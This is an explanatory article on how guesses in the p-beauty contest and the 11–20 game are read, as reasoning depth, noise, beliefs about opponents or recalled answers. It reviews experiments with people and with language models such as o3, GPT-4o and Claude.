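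To test the idea, Goeree and colleagues rearranged the 11–20 game by putting the ten numbers in a row of boxes. A player earned the bonus of 20 by choosing the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. When the numbers rise from left to right, this is the original game. In the "extreme" version, the numbers run from 19 down to 11, with 20 still at the far right. The best response to 20 is then 11, the best response to 11 is 12, and so on, reaching 19 only at level 9.

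If people reasoned up that chain, they would choose the same box positions as before. In the original order, 77% of choices were at levels 1 to 3. In the extreme version, choices clustered on 19 and 20, which were at opposite ends of the row. Hardly anybody thinks that those who chose 19 reasoned nine steps.

The payoffs suggest a simpler reason. Choosing 19 instead of 20 gives up one point, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the bonus is above 5%. Choosing 11 gives up nine points, so the chance must be above 45%. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to pick any number will prefer 19. At the noise level that best fits the original game, the formula predicts that a level-1 player chooses 19 about 34% of the time, 18 and 20 about 20% each, and 11 less than 1%.

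This alone does not require noise at every level, because a plain level-k player who thinks level 0 chooses at random also picks 19. The stronger evidence comes from five other games, which Goeree and colleagues predicted with several theories fitted to the original order and left unchanged. Their score is 0% for a prediction no better than random choice and 100% for one that matches the observed frequencies exactly. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

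| Theory | Level 0 | Errors | Average level τ | Log-likelihood, original game | Score, other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | Always 20 | Ignore cost | 1.85 | −386.8 | 16.9% |
| Level-k | Always 20 | Depend on cost | 1.60 | −373.6 | 60.1% |
| Level-k | Random | Ignore cost | 1.61 | −396.2 | 39.4% |
| Level-k | Random | Depend on cost | 0.97 | −372.7 | 48.5% |
| Noisy introspection | Random | Depend on cost, and players expect them | 1.39 | −360.1 | 81.3% |

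The τ column shows how much the estimated reasoning level depends on the error assumed. The same choices by 72 people give an average level from 0.97 to 1.85. The two level-k versions with cost-dependent errors fit the original game almost equally well, yet their average levels are 1.60 and 0.97.

Quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, scored 79.4%, about as well as noisy introspection. Levels mainly help explain why some people repeat their choices. People made the same choice three times in 26.9% of cases, well above the 16.5% predicted by noisy introspection and the 6.4% predicted by quantal response equilibrium.

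The students' beliefs also support theories in which players expect noise. In level-k theory, each player expects all the others to choose the same box. When Goeree and colleagues asked how many of the other 23 participants would choose each box, none of the 216 forecasts in the 11–20 games put everybody in a single box, and 87% spread them over three to seven boxes.

Noisy introspection accounted for only about half of the individual data in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023), which used a game where two people each name a prize of 27, 30 or 33 euros and receive it unless they name the same one. Another group of players believed that opponents would favour the middle option. Wolff also finds this type of player in existing data from the 11–20 game.

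### A different anchor instead of noise

Wang and colleagues repeated the extreme version in 2026 with the 72 people who had played their beauty contest, and choices again clustered at 19 and 20. The players' messages to their partners provided evidence of why they chose those numbers.

The research assistants classed 31 people as clearly level 0, far more than the 11 in the beauty contest. Only 12 of the 31 chose 20, though the usual assumption implies that all of them would. Eight chose 19, and the rest chose various numbers from 12 to 18. So some of the choices of 19 came from people who were not reasoning about the opponent. Against these level-0 choices, choosing 11 earns an average of 11 + 20 × 12/31 = 18.7, less than the 20 points available for certain. The best response is 19, and the best response to 19 is 20. The puzzling choices can therefore be explained as levels 1 and 2, without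 assuming noise at every step of the reasoning.

But a level-1 player responds to what they believe about level 0, and these beliefs were closer to the standard assumption. The 21 people who revealed such a belief put an average of 70% of the weight on 20. Someone with that average belief would expect to earn 11 + 20 × 0.7 = 25 by choosing 11 and about 21 by choosing 19. The new anchor explains the choices of level-0 players better than it explains the choices of the people reasoning about them.

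Of the 47 people who chose 19 or 20, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff. A person who chooses 19 out of caution is neither making a mistake nor reasoning through successive levels.

Some apparent noise may also come from a wrong anchor. Wang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between people's choices in the beauty contest and in the extreme game (−0.02), which made depth of reasoning look random across games. When they used the levels inferred from the messages, the correlation rose to about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how generously they read the messages. Neither figure quite reaches the usual 5% significance level, so the evidence is only suggestive.

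### What a free error term can fit

A theory that allows for mistakes can explain more data than one that doesn't, and it may be able to explain any data. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that quantal response equilibrium has this problem if the errors are only loosely restricted. The paper's version of the theory adds a random error to the payoff the player sees for each action. For any finite game and any set of choice frequencies in which every action occurs, some distribution of errors makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium, even if the errors average zero and are independent across actions.

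Suppose one of two actions pays 10 points less than the other, and the player's error in valuing the worse action is +11 points 90% of the time and −99 points 10% of the time. The average error is zero, but the worse action looks one point better 90% of the time, so the player chooses it that often. The argument also works for a single person with fixed beliefs. With errors like these, a level-1 player's guesses could peak sharply at 22, with almost none at 33.

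Haile and colleagues add that a good fit in one game is uninformative "no matter the number of replications" unless the errors are strongly restricted. They don't conclude that the theory is wrong. But researchers nearly always use the logit rule, which has only one parameter. In a game with three actions, it confines the predicted frequencies to a curve, so most conceivable data would contradict it. In a symmetric game with two actions, it may rule out very little. Haile and colleagues recommend keeping the errors fixed across related games and testing whether behaviour shifts as predicted. Reordering the 11–20 game allows a similar test.

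Another reply is to restrict the errors without choosing a specific formula for them. In 2005 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey defined regular quantal response equilibrium, in which a better-paying action must always be more likely than a worse one. This excludes the 90% example above. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) reports a game in which 88% of players chose an action that no regular version can make the most common. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) shows that the restriction still matters when the noise becomes very small, because data that fit a regular version can approach only some of a game's Nash equilibria.

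The same restriction limits what noise can explain about guesses of 22. If opponents' guesses scatter widely, the chance of winning presumably rises to one maximum and then falls, so a regular noisy player's guesses would form a single hump. The guesses of Nagel's students peaked near both 33 and 22, with few in between. Noise can explain why a particular level-1 player guessed 22, but it does not easily explain the separate peak there.

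The level-k model has much the same weakness. Goeree and García-Pola describe a two-action game in which level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B. If the shares of the levels are free, the model can fit any frequency of A. If the shares must follow a Poisson distribution, the frequency of A must be between 50% and 62.5%. Regular quantal response equilibrium allows 50% to 66.7%, so it is only slightly less strict in this game. Kader and Lee leave the shares free in their level-k fit.

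### Estimating depth and noise together

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, try to separate reasoning depth from random execution in language models. They tested 22 models, none newer than early 2025, on 13 games with a few actions each, none of which was a guessing game. They had each model play each game 30 times and estimated the depth τ and the precision γ that made the 30 choices most probable. They report γ to avoid mistaking random execution for shallow reasoning.

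Their estimates rest on the assumptions that levels and beliefs follow the cognitive hierarchy model, that level 0 chooses at random, and that a level-k player's precision is γ times k, which makes deeper players more consistent by definition.

Thirty choices may not be enough to estimate both the average reasoning level τ and the precision γ. Suppose a language model defects 24 times out of 30 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. With very high precision, every level above 0 always defects and level 0 defects half the time, so the predicted share of defections is 1 − e^(−τ)/2, which equals 80% when τ is 0.92. But a τ of 3 with a γ of about 0.4 also predicts 80%. Both pairs fit the 24 defections perfectly, even though their values of τ differ by about two steps of reasoning.

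If precision stays high and the model defects 29 times instead of 24, the estimate of τ rises from 0.92 to 2.71 because the answers are more consistent. The game doesn't require that extra depth, since one step of reasoning is enough to see that defecting has the higher payoff.

The opposite problem appears when γ is 0, because every level then chooses at random and the formula gives the same prediction for any τ. For GLM-4, a small open model, Jia and colleagues report a γ of 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, alongside values of τ from 0.17 to 1.49. The data do not support those depths. They report a γ of 0.000 for more than a third of their published combinations of model and game.

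Jia and colleagues also read some chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. OpenAI's o1 had the highest estimated depth in the basic competitive game, 4.74. Nearly all the chains of thought they extracted from it included a plan to use minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A player can use minimax without any belief about how many steps the opponent reasons.

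### Asking the same model many times

Researchers can rarely measure how noisy one person's answers are, because people remember the question and may change their minds. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, with no memory of the earlier ones. Researchers can therefore measure the spread of its answers instead of assuming a standard deviation of 5 or 10.

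Averaging repeated answers makes the levels easier to distinguish. With a standard deviation of 10, a single guess of 22 gave level 2 a probability of 0.49, but ten independent answers averaging 22 raise it to 0.997. The average of a hundred answers from a noisy level-1 player would have a standard error of only 1, so it would almost never be far from 33. A model that keeps averaging 22 is therefore not a level-1 player with an anchor of 50 and errors that cancel out.

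Averaging many answers doesn't remove the errors they share. All the answers come from one prompt and one training history, so if an example in the rules pulls the model towards 14, or if the training texts contain the answer 22, every conversation is affected. Suppose that rewording the prompt typically shifts a model's average by 6, while answers to any one wording have a standard deviation of 10. A hundred answers to one wording would then estimate the model's average across wordings with a standard error of about 6.1. Ten thousand answers would reduce the error only to 6.0, whereas ten answers to each of ten wordings would reduce it to about 2.1. The shift of 6 is invented, but GPT-4's behaviour changed greatly when Kader and Lee left out the group size, which shows that wording can matter a great deal.

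The spread depends on the model and also on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next word. Lowering the temperature can make the answers more uniform without changing the underlying reasoning, and a method like that of Jia and colleagues could then produce a higher estimate of the model's depth of reasoning.

If a hundred fresh conversations all end in a guess of 22, random error around an intended 33 is no longer a believable explanation. The anchor is still unknown, though, and the guess may still reflect recall of the number or doubt that the other players would play the equilibrium. Another thousand conversations with the same prompt would not help to distinguish these possibilities.

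## Reading the guess as equilibrium play or a belief about the other players

A player who knows that 0 is the equilibrium can have a good reason not to choose it, because 0 loses when the others guess high. Under this interpretation, a guess of 22 reflects what the player expects the others to guess but doesn't show how far the player can reason.

A player might be able to prove that 0 is the only equilibrium and also have read that Nagel's students averaged 36.7. She therefore guesses two-thirds of 36.7, which is 24.5. If a large group does average 36.7, her guess is almost exactly right, while a guess of 0 is off by about 24.5 and beats only guesses above 49. But 24.5 falls in Nagel's interval for level 2, so a researcher who counts levels would class her with someone who could not think of a third step.

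The level assigned to her also depends on the average she expects from the other players. If she expects 22.08, the average among *Spektrum*'s readers, she answers 14.7 and counts as level 3, although she has again done a single multiplication. She needs no anchor and no theory of how the others chose their numbers.

The weakness of this account is that it can fit almost any guess. A guess of g is right for a player who expects an average of 1.5 × g, so every guess from 0 to 66.7 is right under some forecast. To test the account, researchers have to change or fix what a player expects and see whether the guess changes.

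### Ability and belief in people

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied the opponents that players faced. They had 91 undergraduates play against one another in groups of eight for a $10 prize. Another 99 each played against seven economics graduate students who had training in such games and had chosen their numbers a few days earlier. A further 85 each played against seven computers that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random, and the instructions explained this.

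Playing against computers removes any doubt about how the opponents reason. The computers' expected average is 50, and the best answer is 31.8 once the player allows for her own number. Anyone who can manage one step of reasoning should therefore answer about 32, even if they could manage ten. The table uses Nagel's intervals.

| Opponents | Average guess | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium | No level |
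|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 35.1 | 8% | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 41% |
| Graduate students | 28.6 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| Random computers | 34.3 | 9% | 49% | – | – | – | 42% |

About half the students in each group reasoned at least one step, but the number of steps they displayed depended on their opponents. Against computers, nearly all of that half were at level 1. Some of them would presumably have gone to level 2 or 3 against classmates, but stopped at one step because that was correct against computers. The averages, 35.1 against classmates and 34.3 against computers, barely reflect this change.

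Each student in these three groups faced only one kind of opponent, so the comparison is between groups. Agranov and colleagues therefore asked 54 more students for eight guesses each, one for each mix of opponents from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. A little over half of the 54 seemed to choose at random throughout, and the others accounted for the fall.

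*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) presents a theory that separates a player's ability from her beliefs about her opponents. Players act as if they weigh the effort of another step of thinking against what they could gain from it, so their depth of reasoning depends on both ability and the stakes. The level a player displays is roughly the smaller of her own depth and one more than the depth she attributes to her opponents, so she can use fewer steps than she has worked out when she thinks they are less sophisticated.

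Suppose Ann can reason five steps and thinks the others reason one, while Ben can reason two and thinks the others reason five. Both play at level 2 and answer 22.2. If they now learn that the others reason four steps, Ann's answer drops to 6.6 and Ben's stays at 22.2. Before they learned this, no number of repeated guesses could have distinguished them.

Agranov and colleagues allow Ben to do better. They suppose that a level-2 student facing graduate students assumes they are at level 3 and responds to that, lowering her guess from 22 to about 9.5. In Alaoui and Penta's theory, a student who can do this had not reached her limit when she guessed 22. The two approaches define a limit differently, but neither treats the guess against classmates as a measure of it.

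*Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?* (Jin, 2021) used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's, to estimate how many people who display level 2 have reached the limit of their reasoning. People played some of these games simultaneously and others in sequence. Choosing the same way in the sequential games takes one extra step of reasoning, which players already at their limit can't manage. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players were at their limit. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people look past an obvious wrong answer, supported the division between these players and the rest.

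So both explanations of a level-2 choice are common among people. But Jin's proportions come from a different type of game and may not hold for guesses of 22.

### The same model against people and against AI

A researcher can describe different opponents to the same language model in separate conversations. The model's trained abilities stay the same, so a change in its guesses is hard to attribute to a fixed limit on reasoning.

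Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, did this with 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim used three prompts that described the two-thirds game in the same words and differed only in the opponents, who were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Kim ran each prompt 50 times on each model, for 4,200 trials in total, and set the reasoning models to their maximum effort. Kim instructed the models to give an explanation and then a number, and did not tell them the size of the group.

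Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents than against humans. Across these 21, the median guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models, and 0 against AI models like themselves. Twelve of them had a median of exactly 0 in both AI conditions, and the other nine had a median above 0 in at least one.

The table gives the median guesses of eight models. The number in brackets is the nearest level, counted from 50.

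| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22 (2) | 0 (equilibrium) | 0 (equilibrium) |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 (2) | 0 (equilibrium) | 0 (equilibrium) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 (2) | 9 (4) | 7.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 22 (2) | 15 (3) | 11 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 (0) | 50 (0) | 50 (0) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 (1) | 33 (1) | 33 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 (2) | 22 (2) | 22 (2) |
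| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 (equilibrium) | 0 (equilibrium) | 0 (equilibrium) |

A grader who saw only the first column would put o3 at level 2, the same as Claude 3.5 Haiku, while one who saw only the second would call it fully rational. Both columns show the same model playing the same game, and only a few words about the other players differ.

For o3 and GPT-5, this is good evidence that a guess of 22 is not the limit of their reasoning. A guess of 20 to 22 is right if the expected average is 30 to 33, which is a sensible forecast for a group of students. The models may also have thought for longer about AI opponents than about people, and the medians can't rule this out. But a model that stops early because it expects little reasoning from its opponents still fits the belief account.

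The last four models in the table gave the same answer however the prompt described the opponents. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer was always 22, which matches o3's against humans. It may expect people and AI models to guess alike, it may be unable to take a third step of reasoning, or it may be repeating a familiar answer. The belief account is least convincing for GPT-4.1 nano, because a median of 0 against humans would require a forecast about people that is almost never right.

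Calling the zeros "fully rational" also assumes that the forecast behind them is correct. Suppose all 28 models entered one contest, each playing its median guess against other AI models. The average would be 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, and every model that guessed 0 would lose. Those models overestimate the field, since it includes GPT-3.5 Turbo at 50 and Claude 3 Haiku at 33.

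All of Kim's models were available by October 2025. No published study of this design appears to cover models released in the second half of 2026, so we can't tell from such studies whether the newest models still distinguish people from AI so sharply. A related test, *BehaviorBench* (2026), has models play the two-thirds game against recorded human choices, aiming to make good decisions for themselves rather than imitate a person. To succeed, a model must forecast people's choices well, and one that always answered 0 would rarely win.

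### Self-awareness and simpler explanations

Kim interprets the shift as self-awareness, defined as the capacity to adjust strategic reasoning to the type of opponent, and does not claim that the models are conscious. But the large shift, from 20 to 0, occurs between opponents described as humans and opponents described as "other AI models", and neither description requires the model to consider itself. Undergraduates guessed lower against graduate students because of what they thought of graduate students. A model that has learned the common idea that computers are logical and people are not could shift in the same way.

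Only the change from "other AI models" to "AI models like you" concerns the model itself, and its effect is small. In Kim's full results, nine of the 21 models had a lower median guess against opponents like themselves, by between 0.25 and 5 points. The other twelve were already at 0 and could not go lower. Average guesses were lower in 20 of the 21, so the effect is probably real, but "like you" also describes the opponents. It makes them less likely to include weak models and suggests that they will follow the same argument. A model that has just written out the steps to 0 can then use that text alone to predict that they will guess 0.

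Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording. The paper is inconsistent about that wording, because the results section describes the AI opponents as "advanced" but the prompts printed in the methods section do not. If the prompts the models received included that word, it gave them another reason to guess low.

Kim's classification of self-awareness is also narrower than the definition. Gemini 2.0 Flash had medians of 16 against humans, 10 against other AI models and 10.5 against models like itself. It clearly distinguished people from AI, but Kim counts it as lacking self-awareness because its median against models like itself was half a point higher than against other AI models. A model that expected deeper reasoning from people than from AI would also fail, however sharply it distinguished them, because passing requires a particular view of AI.

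People guess high in this game, and a player who wants to win has to allow for that. So a guess of 20 doesn't show a low opinion of people either, though Kim describes the models as having "strong priors about human inferiority".

### Playing students and playing like students

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave language models the role of a participant in five earlier studies of people. They built 16 scenarios from those studies and collected 50 answers to each from five models available in 2024. The prompts described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference. The table gives the average guesses in four scenarios where p was 2/3, and its first row shows the human participants' averages.

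| Player | 18 players, students | 18 players, game theory audience | 2 players, students | 2 players, economics or psychology audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 29.31 | 18.98 | 35.57 | 21.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.78 | 7.40 | 25.48 | 14.20 |
| GPT-4o | 23.70 | 5.90 | 24.14 | 15.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.64 | 4.10 | 21.34 | 10.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.50 | 2.74 | 25.52 | 10.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.82 | 37.76 | 44.70 | 45.52 |

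In the games with 18 players, every model except Llama guessed far lower against game theorists than against students. GPT-4o's guess of 23.70 against students would count as level 2, and its guess of 5.90 against game theorists as level 5.

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models, apart from Llama, tend to overestimate their opponents, because they guess lower than the human participants did. But anybody who wants to win should guess a third below the average they expect. The students averaged 29.31, so the target was near 19.5. Three of the models guessed slightly above that, so if anything they underestimated the students a little. The same three did overestimate the game theorists, guessing between 4 and 7.5 when the target was about 12.7.

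The prompts told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a low guess against game theorists may come from the model acting the part of a game theorist. In one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described itself as someone with a low cognitive reflection score who goes with a first instinct, and guessed 35. Its guesses averaged 41.94 in that scenario and 6.74 when the prompt described high scorers. The description changed both the opponents and the ability that the model was supposed to imitate, so the two effects cannot be separated using the guesses alone.

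Zhang and Sarkar tell the model in the prompt how deeply its opponents reason, so a wrong answer is harder to attribute to a different belief about them. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the model has to work out the level from nested sentences, while for deeper opponents the prompt names the level. Zhang and Sarkar warn that comparisons between these two groups therefore mix the effect of depth with the effect of wording.

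### Two players, and no forecast needed

With only two players, the right choice does not depend on the opponent. Call the lower number a and the higher number b. Their average, (a + b)/2, is the midpoint between them. The target is two-thirds of that average, so it lies below the midpoint and is closer to a, which means the lower number always wins.

A guess of 0 therefore beats every positive number and ties with another 0. This makes 0 weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than any alternative and sometimes does better. For example, 0 and 22 both win if the opponent chooses 50, but only 0 wins if the opponent chooses 10. A player who is certain that the opponent will go above 22 loses nothing by choosing 22, but has no reason to prefer it to 0.

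A belief about the other player thus cannot explain a choice of 22 here, so the contest tests whether a player has understood the structure of the game. People do poorly on this test. In an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, which Alekseenko and colleagues replicated with models, 10% of students and 37% of the economics and psychology audience chose 0.

The 2024 models also did poorly, with averages against students ranging from 21 to 45. All except Llama guessed much lower against the conference audience, although the best choice is the same against any opponent. A model's response to a description of its opponents therefore doesn't prove that it understands why opponents matter.

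One of GPT-4o's answers against a first-year student shows how easily an explanation can mislead. GPT-4o named 0 as the equilibrium, argued that students without training in game theory would not get that far, and chose 22. This reasoning would clearly fit the belief account in a game with 18 players, but with two players choosing 22 is a mistake, unless GPT-4o was imitating a student, as the prompt arguably invited it to do. In Kader and Lee's study, o1-preview did better and almost always chose a number at or near 0 against a single opponent.

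### People guessing against language models

People also adjust to AI opponents, though by less. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students in Edinburgh play three-player contests for £3. Their guesses averaged 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, but more than a third guessed higher.

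Much of the difference came from guesses of 0, which rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize. Any other number would also have split the prize if all three players had chosen it.

The order of the games may explain part of the change, because every student played against people first and could have learned from thinking about the game. In three of the four sessions, the students had played at least one other version of the game before the human contest that Barak and Costa-Gomes used for comparison. In those sessions, the average difference was only 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

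The students' forecasts were wrong, because GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had both answered 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes put the question to them beforehand. Against two guesses of 50, every whole number from 0 to 49 wins, so the students who chose 0 won despite expecting quite different guesses. A player can win with a wrong belief or lose after reasoning well.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments of another game, Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide a fixed budget among several contests and try to win most of them. More than 200 people played, and they hardly changed their strategies when language models joined. A player whose choice stays the same may therefore still be able to tell opponents apart.

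### A guess of 0

A guess of 0 has four possible explanations, even though it seems to show the deepest reasoning. The player may have worked out the equilibrium and expect the others to choose it too, or may be a level-k player who takes 12 or more steps, since 50 × (2/3)^12 is about 0.4, which rounds to 0 if guesses are whole numbers. A player can also repeat that the answer "should" be 0, the best-known fact about the game, without deriving anything. Finally, a player may hope to share the prize, as the Edinburgh students did.

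The explanation a model gives with its number may not show whether it was playing the equilibrium or acting on a belief about the other players. In a two-player game, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose 0 and correctly described it as the choice that nobody can improve on alone. Earlier in the same answer, it had claimed that if everyone picks 66, two-thirds of the average is still 66, when it is actually 44. Gemini reached the right number for two players, but the first step in its explanation was wrong, and it did not mention that the lower number always wins.

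Against many human opponents, 0 is usually a poor choice. GPT-4.1 nano would rank above o3 on closeness to equilibrium, because its median guess against humans was 0 and o3's was 22, but o3 would be much more likely to win a contest with Nagel's students. Alekseenko and colleagues mention a similar finding about people by Gill and colleagues. Higher cognitive ability moves guesses towards 0, while people with better judgement guess lower on average but are less inclined to choose 0 itself.

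A guess of 0 is more informative when it appears only against some opponents. None of Agranov and colleagues' undergraduates guessed below 1 against their classmates, but 10% did against graduate students. In Kim's data, o1 answered 0 in all 100 trials with AI opponents and averaged 20.3 against humans. That pattern rules out a fixed habit of answering 0 and is consistent with a forecast of the opponents. The forecast explains when o1 chooses 0, but not whether it derived the number or remembered it.

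## Reading the guess as a recalled answer

Textbooks, lecture notes and web pages explain the p-beauty contest in much the same way, going from 50 to 33 to 22 and ending with the equilibrium at 0. A language model is trained to predict the next words in texts like these. When a prompt describes the game, 33, 22 and 0 are likely answers because they followed similar descriptions in the training text, so a model can output 22 without reasoning about the other players.

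This account relies only on the ordinary process by which developers train language models. It does not assume an anchor, a belief about a crowd or a limit on reasoning. It also explains why a model might give the same answer in every conversation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in Kim's study. Its weakness is that it does not predict which of the several numbers in the texts a given model will repeat.

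### A number, a recipe or a calculation

A model that recalls a number repeats an answer it has seen given for the game, such as 22. A model that recalls a recipe follows a method, such as "take 50 and multiply by p twice", and does some arithmetic without working out why the method suits the game in the prompt. A model that calculates starts from the rules it has been given, works out what the others are likely to choose, and then finds the number that would win.

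All three give 22 in the standard game. The table shows what each gives when the game changes, with a level-2 player as the example of calculation.

| Change to the game | Recalled number | Recalled recipe, 50 × p × p | Level-2 calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same rules | 22 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| p = 1/2 | 22 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| p = 0.7 | 22 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Numbers from 0 to 200 | 22 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

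The obvious test for memorised answers is to change p. This exposes a recalled number, but not a recalled recipe that multiplies a fixed starting number by p twice, because the recipe's result changes with p. Doubling the range of allowed guesses exposes this recipe, but a slightly more general one, "take the midpoint and multiply by p twice", still passes.

Reading the model's chain of thought doesn't help much either, because following the recipe produces the same written steps as working them out. Even changing the opponents may not reveal recall. According to the texts, people usually stop after one or two steps and perfectly rational players choose 0. A model could recall "two steps" for humans and "0" for computers, and so produce the shift that Kim found without forecasting its opponents' choices.

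No sharp line separates a recipe from a calculation. Long division is a recipe people learn at school, but a person who uses it is still calculating. The formula 50 × p × p falls short because it uses only one of the game's rules. The more rules a method takes into account, the less it matters that the model learned it from a book.

A model that multiplied 50 by p twice would still count as level 2 at p = 4/3. Estimated depth falls there, which suggests that some models follow an even narrower recipe than that.

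### Models that can recite the rules

One way to test whether a game appeared in a model's training data is to ask the model for the game's instructions. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) did this 100 times per model for two games. The models gave the correct rules of the beauty contest in 75 to 100% of attempts. For the 11–20 game, only Claude 3 Sonnet ever gave the correct rules, in 2.9% of attempts.

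Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game for their main experiment because it is newer and less famous, so models were less likely to have memorised it. They tested eight models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four of Llama) in 1,000 separate conversations each. Every model except GPT-3.5 mostly requested 20 or 19, which are the choices of levels 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues take 17, the level-3 request, as typical of the 108 people in Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment.

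The models seem to reason as deeply as people in a game they can recite but less deeply in one they cannot, as the recall account predicts. The comparison is loose, though, because Gao and colleagues took the beauty-contest results from other studies, which used different prompts and some different models.

Some of the models also got the rules of the 11–20 game wrong. Two versions of Claude 3 sometimes stated that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more than the opponent, not one less. GPT-3.5 often picked 12, 15 or 16 on the mistaken premise that this was the highest amount that guaranteed a profit, when the highest is 20. A model that reverses the bonus rule will appear to reason at a shallow level whether or not it relies on memory elsewhere.

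Gao and colleagues also tried two variants from the original experiment. In one, a request of 20 earns the bonus against a request of 11, and in the other, every request below 20 costs the player the same amount. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers as before in both. Repeating the answers looks like memorisation, but it is also what a level-1 player who read the rules carefully would do, because 19 is the best reply to 20 in all three versions.

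Reciting the rules shows only that a model has seen the game. An economist who teaches the game can recite its rules and still think about her opponents when she plays. Models will also become familiar with the 11–20 game over time. Gao and colleagues warn that their results could change once a model learns the game or their paper about it. Their data come from early 2024, and researchers have since published more work on language models and this game. Anyone who uses it as an unmemorised test in late 2026 would therefore have to repeat the recitation check first.

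### Disguising the game

Rewording the rules might stop a model from recognising a familiar game. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) obscured the description of a two-player beauty contest for this reason. Four models played 25 rounds each. Their average guesses were 29.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.3 for GPT-4o mini and 11.2 for GPT-4o.

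None of the models ever chose 0, which cannot lose in a two-player game, although some people in the original human experiment did. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Most studies of the game have more than two players, where 0 is not an obvious answer, and the models may have applied the usual step-by-step method to a game that does not need it.

The software's instructions could also explain the missing zeros. They asked each model first to predict the opponent's number and then to choose its own based on that prediction. This steers a model towards replying to a forecast, which the two-player game does not require.

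The formal definition of the game also differs from the usual one in that it rewards a player for being near the target, whereas in the human experiment the player only had to be nearer than the opponent. Suppose the opponent picks 50. A player who picks 25 makes the average 37.5 and the target exactly 25, which is a perfect score under the formal definition. If the prompt described the payoff this way, 0 would have been a mistake.

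Trencsenyi and colleagues did not report a version with plain wording, so the effect of the disguise is unknown. The nearest comparison is a two-player game run by Alekseenko and colleagues with plain wording, in which GPT-4o averaged about 24 when playing a first-year student. In the same role, it averaged 14 with the disguised wording. Plain wording could lead the model to recall a memorised answer of about 22, but the two prompts differed in many other ways.

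A second measure of depth is the number of nested beliefs ("I think that she thinks that...") in the models' own reasoning texts. GPT-4o's average guess corresponds to level 3.7 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to level 1.3, yet their texts contained about the same number of nested beliefs, 2.3 and 2.2. GPT-4o thus reached a higher level without reasoning any further about the other player, which fits the recipe account quite well. However, the models counted the nested beliefs themselves, so the measure may not be reliable.

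Disguising a game can also leave its structure recognisable. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that leaves out the game's name and the prison story, and calls the two choices blue and yellow. The payoffs still come from an earlier study of people, and a model trained on many such dilemmas could recognise one from the order of the payoffs. Similarly, any description of the beauty contest has to mention a fraction of an average, which few other games involve.

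### Levels attached to a type of game

Teo goes further than the other researchers and concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has tied to a category of game. The evidence comes from six Qwen 2.5 models, which are open models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally guessed lower in the beauty contest, with two exceptions that are more informative than the trend.

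The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. An answer this stable suggests a fixed formula or a fixed number. The obvious formula is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, which gives 44.44. However, the prompt gave the multiplier as 0.6667, which produces 44.449, or 44.45 after rounding. The model may have treated 0.6667 as two-thirds, recalled the number 44.44, or cut off the last digit of 44.449. It could also have calculated 44.44 from the rules by ruling out numbers that are too high, twice in a row.

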